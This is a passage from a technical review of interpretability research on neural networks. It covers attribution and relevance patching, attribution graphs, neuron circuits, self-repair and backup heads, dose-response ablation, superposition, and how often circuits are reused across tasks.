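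In tests on real models, relevance patching still did much better than attribution patching when the replacement came from another sentence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because holding the attention weights fixed ignores part of what attention does. Unlike a gradient, relevance patching also needs suitable rules for each type of layer.

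### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error ran from 7.4% for a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 68.7% for factual recall in Pythia-410M.

Zhang and Wang found that the error in attribution estimates came mostly from the rest of the network rather than from the patched unit's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole path from unit to output was 2 to 66 times that of the unit alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the unit's own curvature made the estimates worse. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest effect under real patching, but attribution ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

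The proposed remedy adds the second-order term for the whole network, in one step or several. For the name task in GPT-2, one step reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and five steps reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for the approximation, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

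A one-step correction also takes more computation than patching. For one component, the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching takes a single forward pass and gives the exact answer, so there seems to be little reason to correct the estimate instead of patching.

Zhang and colleagues use a limited number of exact patches to find patterns in the estimates' errors. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Many errors on a single prompt also had the same sign. They therefore patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates they haven't checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. When they estimated a component's average effect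 over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75 to 79%.

Errors also depend on whether the attribution matches the intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) tested every connection in an artificial network whose wiring follows a map of a fly's visual system. The attribution methods ranked important connections highly whether a connection's value was replaced with zero, a mean or a value from another input. But the size of a score was meaningful only for the replacement it was designed around. About half of the important connections the methods missed were inhibitory, meaning they reduce activity in the receiving unit.

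An imperfect estimate is good enough for some purposes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) used attribution to predict which sums a model would get right, then repeated the analysis with real interventions on 13 models. The circuit's effect was positively related to accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and number format, and the strength of this relationship using attribution correlated at 0.74 with its strength using interventions. However, different attribution methods often disagree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the component scores from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

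### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed attribution graphs to show how a model's components affect one another on a single prompt. A list of important components doesn't show these effects.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". With the largest transcoder trained on an 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions.

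For the prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues then build a more exact version. They hold the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps at the values they took in the original run. They also add "error nodes", which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. Because they have frozen the other nonlinear steps, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

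$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the linear paths between them. Finally, an algorithm removes nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

One prompt introduced the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ended with "(N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, but "National" had little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the method cannot show.

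That omission can be serious. When a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter beside 1945 but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

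The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer, and the model's reply depends on that suppression. Error nodes also leave gaps because they have no inputs and no interpretation. When a request for malware used scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

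Matching the output exactly doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original, so Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with interventions on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they perturbed both models, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Their perturbation experiments also generally held attention patterns fixed, so they provide little evidence about effects that work by redirecting attention.

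Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other models and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Circuits of neurons, tested by intervention

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the replacement model's reconstruction errors by tracing the original network's MLP neurons. Whether or not neurons are the right units, the study is a useful test of attribution because it selects neurons with one method and evaluates them with another.

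The main task asks Llama 3.1 8B to choose between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They mean-ablated all but the highest-scoring neurons and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs, this time relative to a fully ablated model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

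Here $m$ is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. They measured it for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, and the model with every candidate neuron ablated, $\varnothing$. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also tested necessity by ablating the circuit instead, for which the ideal score is 0.

With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and took ten backward passes instead of one. Arora and colleagues then scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons. Keeping about 10% of these connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour.

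These results show that the scores can pick out a group of neurons that matter together. The individual scores could still be inaccurate, because a group can work well even if the ranking within it is wrong.

A second test looked at smaller groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. The group for the general idea of a state did not change the top answer, even though its neurons had high attribution scores.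 The test was fairly lenient, since the researchers chose the neurons by hand and a factor for each group.

### Learned gate weights

Some networks have a gate, which multiplies each input feature by a weight between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gate along with the rest of the network. The weights seem to provide importance scores without extra computation, but a high weight may not mean that the feature matters.

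Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested this on simulated EEG, the electrical activity recorded by scalp electrodes. The network had to infer four properties of a simulated patch of brain from seven statistics of the signal. One kind of gate weighted each statistic independently, while the other made the statistics compete by requiring their weights to sum to 1. For comparison, the researchers left out one statistic at a time and retrained the network from scratch, using nine random seeds. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain.

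| Statistic | $R^2$ lost on retraining without it | Rank by retraining | Rank by independent gate | Rank by competing gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

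The gate ranks come from multiplying each weight by the size of the statistic. Their average correlation with the retraining results was −0.607 for the independent gate and −0.556 for the competing one. Using the weights alone gave weaker negative correlations of −0.298 and −0.214. Poor performance doesn't explain the negative correlations, because the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.791 without a gate and 0.792 with the independent one.

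A gate weight is hard to interpret partly because later layers can compensate for it. A gate weight of 0.5 followed by a connection of strength 2 has the same effect as a gate weight of 1 followed by a connection of strength 1. Nothing in training favors the version in which the gate reflects importance.

Still, the retraining results describe new networks rather than the gated one. Total signal power is the only one of the seven statistics that changes when the whole signal gets stronger, so the other six can't supply that information. Dominant frequency may be easier to replace, since Hjorth mobility also reflects how fast the signal varies. The study shows that gate weights are a poor guide to which measurements are worth collecting. Showing that they also misrepresent the trained network would require ablating each statistic in that network without retraining.

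### Plausible explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for studying neural networks give plausible explanations even when the network's weights are random. The paper cites such results for attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and automatic searches for circuits, among others. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

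Its example is BERT, a language model, with fully random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive at the usual threshold of significance, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. A random network can still pass on information about the words in its input, so a probe's success may not reflect anything the network has learned.

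The output of a random network also depends on its units, and an attribution score may estimate their effects quite accurately even though the network has no mechanism learned from data. The result therefore counts against treating a sensible-looking attribution as evidence of such a mechanism, but it does not show how well the score predicts the effect of an intervention.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors. They would report how large the remaining errors are and how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and the choice of method. They would also repeat the analysis on a suitable comparison, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network, or the same network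 with shuffled labels. Each comparison rules out a different alternative. The extra computation can be modest, since 20 random comparisons are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe flexibility, are already statistical remedies. This is its reply to the objection that better methods would solve these problems without a new statistical framework. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

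Random comparisons don't help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. If two pathways can each produce the answer, a circuit containing either one may pass the same test, and collecting more data of the same kind won't separate them. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't always help either, because many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and minimal. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits and using more targeted interventions to narrow the set.

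## Why can a network keep working after losing a feature it uses?

Suppose a network outputs $\max(h_1, h_2)$, and both values are 1. Setting either value to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Someone who tested the values one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

### Dividing credit between redundant components

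The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to score redundant components. To calculate it, researchers remove every component, then put them back one at a time and record how much each adds to the output. A component's score is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. In the example, the first component put back raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

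Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to the units of a network. With $n$ units, the score of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $S$ runs over all groups of the other units, and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the units in $S$ are working. For the two components above, this gives $\tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.5$. A unit that never adds anything scores zero, and two units that always add the same amount get the same score.

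The Shapley value therefore measures how much a component adds, on average, when a random selection of the others is present. That is a reasonable basis for dividing credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the component from the full network. Each component scores 0.5 for both $\max(h_1, h_2)$, which needs only one of the components, and $\min(h_1, h_2)$, which needs both, so the Shapley value, like integrated gradients, doesn't distinguish the two functions.

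*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of combination an OR gate and the second an AND gate. A search that removes connections one at a time finds every input to an AND gate, but it can miss an OR gate altogether or keep only the input tested last. A researcher can instead run the network on an altered prompt and restore one original activation at a time. This finds the inputs to an OR gate, because either one is enough to bring the output back, but it misses the inputs to an AND gate, because restoring only one has no effect.

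Chen and colleagues ran both searches on GPT-2 small and labelled a connection as an OR input if only the restoring search found it. Removing one such connection had little effect, which partly follows from the selection method. More informatively, on the name task, the inputs to an OR gate almost all came from components with the same function, while AND gates typically combined components with different functions.

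### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found redundancy in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the name task. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The other four varied more, and two of them attended equally to both names and copied both.

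Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, since a network trained with random parts missing might learn to cope with damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They replaced one layer's output at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After some of these replacements, a later attention layer added more to the predicted token's score than it had before. They called this the Hydra effect.

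A second response came from some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the predicted token. They lowered it less after an attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

A toy model shows the difference between backup and erasure. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$. In a true backup, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, and becomes $u$ if something changes $x$. In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, at $u$ with the backup and at 0 with erasure. Only the backup starts doing something new, because the erasing component still computes $-x$, which is now 0.

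*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that works much like this. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's score. When those components are ablated, the head has no prediction to suppress, which partly offsets the loss. This effect explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

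### Measuring self-repair

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components recompute their activations. The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the score through the residual stream alone, with every other component held fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

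$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablation reduces this to about zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text instead of one task. It occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded a head's original direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

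Part of the explanation was the rescaling step before the readout, which inflates the remaining scores when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. If the step divides the stream by $S$ before the ablation and by a smaller number $S'$ afterward, the change in the score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ rather than $-0.5$. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, although they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

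Another part came from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, at least one neuron offset 10% or more of one head's direct effect, but the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

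Rushing and Nanda also suggested that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the first to do it leaving a signal that the job is done. In support, they found that the backup heads also copied names when given the state that the name movers normally read. But self-repair did not seem to occur for some heads with basic functions, such as those that attend to the previous token. Overall, they thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

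### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares the network only with the component intact and with it removed. This comparison cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component whose output changes in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

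Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The outcome was a margin, calculated as the average score of words for the right verdict minus the average score of words for the wrong one.

They first looked for a "core" of neurons that carried the verdict. For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, setting the activation to $v$ amounts to a dose of

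$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of 1. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0 and removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, a complete swap. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2 and goes beyond the swap. For a pair with activations of 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. The strength of the standard methods therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose it.

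Measuring a later direction's response requires a nested intervention. Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and recorded the margin. Holding the core at that dose, they then replaced the later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had set the core equally far from the midpoint on the other side. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution at that dose, $E(\lambda)$. The core has the same value before and after the replacement, so its own effect on the margin cancels out.

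Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At a dose of 0, the core is the same for both statements, so "own" is what the direction contributes using information from outside the core. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the direction passes on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if its slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

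The table compares two hypothetical counterweights with a hypothetical backup that switches on only when the core's signal is gone.

| Dose on the core | Counterweight: own = 0, $\gamma$ = −0.5 | Counterweight: own = 0.5, $\gamma$ = −0.5 | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three contributions rise by 0.5 when the signal disappears, so each would look like compensation in an ordinary ablation. The second counterweight and the backup make the same contribution when the signal is fully present and when it is absent, and differ only at the intermediate dose.

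### Opposition that was already there

The core was a single neuron in Llama and two neurons in each of the other models. Swapping the core's activations reduced the combined margin for a pair of statements by 52.7% (Llama) to 56.6% (Mistral). A swap removes evidence for the right verdict and also inserts evidence for the wrong one, so removing the signal alone would probably reduce the margin less.

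Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later directions. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

They tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicting the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was at most 9% of the range of a direction's response, and the predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup with a threshold would have stayed flat until the signal was weak enough and then risen.

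Many counterweights also opposed the verdict before any intervention. One neuron in Qwen lowered the combined margin by 5.7 in the intact model and by 1.0 after a complete swap of the core. An ablation study would record this change as repair, although the neuron still opposed the right verdict, only less strongly as the core's signal changed. The results therefore suggest that ablation reduces existing opposition instead of switching on a backup.

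The weights provide some further support. A direction's slope tended to be steeper when the weights it reads through more closely matched those the core writes through, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted the direction's effect in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific evidence of compensation. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

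### How far the dose law reaches

Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions by vocabulary, keeping those that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" or "wrong". They did this before running any doses, so they couldn't pick directions that fitted the law. But the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays in this selection may not hold for the rest of the network. The main task also has only two possible verdicts, which the researchers read at a single token. Nobody knows whether the same law describes compensation while a model writes a longer answer.

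The law is also certified only for doses between −1 and 1, the range between the core's natural activations on the two statements. Past a complete swap, the responses level off. Zero ablation can fall well outside that range, as in the example above, so the straight line may not predict its effect. Even within the range, the test at intermediate doses shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve.

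On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results for the backup heads when they measured each head's effect with the name movers intact and then ablated. One backup head lowered the margin between the names by 0.36 with the name movers intact and raised it by 0.24 with them ablated, as a counterweight might. Another raised the margin by 0.05 with them intact and 0.31 with them ablated, so it could be a backup or a counterweight whose two terms nearly cancel in the intact model.

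Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect in both conditions, so in this experiment they seem to have been working alongside the name movers all along. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt with different names, whereas Wang and colleagues had patched in averages and looked at direct effects. The two studies could therefore classify the same head differently.

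The dose law is good evidence that released opposition is common among the directions tested. It doesn't rule out real backups, and the heads on the name task may include both.

### When removing components together helps

A small ablation effect shows that replacing a component changes the output little, for the chosen inputs and replacement, while the rest of the network remains available. The component may still be active. The head that adds $x$ has $0.7x$ of its contribution canceled by other components, so the output depends on it by only $0.3x$. The small effect correctly measures that dependence and would be misleading only as a measure of what the head writes.

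Joint ablation, which removes more than one component, helps when another component might supply the same answer. If the output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$, removing $h_2$ after $h_1$ destroys it. If a neuron only opposes a head, removing the neuron after the head changes nothing more, because the neuron was only responding to the head. Removing the neuron from the intact network is more useful, because the score rises and reveals the opposition.

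Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the name task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. As a group, the backup heads already contributed 0.57 directly in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that part of the repair came from their response.

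To avoid testing every group of heads, Gong and colleagues start with a set that a researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of ablating each other head with and without that set, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the documented backup heads, while the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Starting from other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed gave an average of only 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right heads. On a broader range of behaviours, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was 0.123.

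Restoring a component can also reveal redundancy. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored one name mover head's activation in a run on an altered prompt, the margin rose by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing that head's signal from the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth among heads for this effect.

However, a larger ablation doesn't always do more damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the circuit for the name task, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44 if the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 if the circuit was already gone, so whether those heads help or hurt depends on what else is still working.

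## Does a network rely on a few units or on many?

The backup heads on the name task show that several components can share one job. One component can also do several jobs, and removing it then damages features that the researcher did not intend to affect. Researchers have long disagreed about how common such components are, and they resumed the debate in late 2026.

### Local and distributed representations

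In a local representation, each feature has its own unit. If one unit represents French and another German, ablating the first removes only the French feature. In a distributed representation, each feature involves many units and each unit takes part in many features.

Spreading features over several units doesn't by itself make them interfere. Suppose a network has two units and represents French along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and German along (−0.8, 0.6). Each feature uses both units, so ablating either unit damages French and German alike. But the directions are perpendicular, so removing the French direction leaves the German one unchanged.

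A layer with $d$ units can have at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store extra features this way, with some interference between them. The interference is low if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. The hypothesis would also explain polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things.

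### Three features in two units

The smallest useful example has three features in a layer of two units, with directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. An active feature adds its direction to the activations $h$, and the next layer reads feature $i$ by applying ReLU to $d_i \cdot h$. If only feature 2 is active, the dot products are 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the others, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero. Two units can therefore represent three features perfectly, as long as only one is active at a time. If two are active, each reads as 0.5. If all three are active, their directions sum to zero, so every feature reads as 0.

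Now suppose a researcher removes $d_1$ to see what feature 1 does. On an input where only feature 2 is active,

$$h' = d_2 - (d_2 \cdot d_1)\, d_1 = \left(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_2 \cdot h' = 0.75$$

The readout of feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 was absent from the input. Setting the first unit to zero has the same effect, because $d_1$ lies exactly along that unit.

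| Active feature | First unit | Second unit | Readout, intact | Readout without first unit | Readout without second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing a random direction in this layer as a control would cut every feature's readout by 0.5 on average. Removing $d_1$ cuts feature 1's readout by 1 and its neighbours' readouts by only 0.25, so this ablation is still much more specific than a random one.

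If two directions have a dot product of $c$, removing one lowers the readout of the other from 1 to $1 - c^2$. In a layer with thousands of units, $c$ might be 0.1, and the other direction's readout would then fall by only 1%. The damage can still add up when a researcher removes many directions at once.

### Circuits that recur, and circuits that are specific

If a task depends on a fixed set of components, the same ones should appear across prompts, and removing them should hurt performance on that task more than on others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested both predictions on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions.

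For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component by attribution and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap for a task is the accuracy it loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is zeroed. They did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components and once with single MLP neurons.

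| Components | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across inputs but are hardly specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are task-specific, but they differ greatly between inputs. Ablating units by setting them to their mean instead of zero gave similar results.

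Some of the reuse arises because circuits have little room to differ. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so a circuit has 24 places. With EAP-IG, MLPs took nearly all of these places on every task, and the model has only 26 MLPs to choose from. But in the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads made up between half and three-quarters of each circuit, and the average gap was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the lack of specificity isn't just an effect of having too few components to choose from.

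In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. These 17 components seem to be general-purpose. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm, as even addition and science questions share components. Earlier researchers had taken such overlap as a sign of a shared algorithm.

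Which components a circuit includes also depends heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching had an average overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Recurring neurons may not be the important ones

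The few recurring neurons can be important even when reuse is low. Averaged over the tasks, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the original score. But on the name task, removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani also repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across prompts on the name task left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name many thousands of times less likely. They propose that the recurring features represent the sentence template, which is the same every time, while the features that pick out the name change with the prompt.

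Feature circuits were otherwise much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and both were about equally specific. So the trade-off between recurrence and specificity doesn't seem to come only from using neurons as the unit.

The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Most of this difference comes from the selection rule, so it need not contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top 10% of the features with a nonzero score, which numbered about 10,700 to 31,100 per prompt. Removing the feature circuits still did about as much damage as removing the larger neuron circuits.

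### Reuse over the course of training

Li and Subramani also followed circuits of heads and MLPs through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Here they counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it was 7–19% on addition and 19–26% on the name task. A final training stage on selected data raised it to 30–33% on the colour question and lowered it to 7% on the name task.

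Accuracy on most of the tasks was near chance until the final stage of training, so the early circuits can't have been circuits for solving them. The results therefore don't establish that training replaces a few general components with many specialised ones. A barely trained network may simply send everything through the same components. The name task is the clearest exception. A larger circuit for that task, made from the top 30% of components, was clearly necessary from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage and much less necessary after the final stage.

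### The case that most neurons have one job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer.

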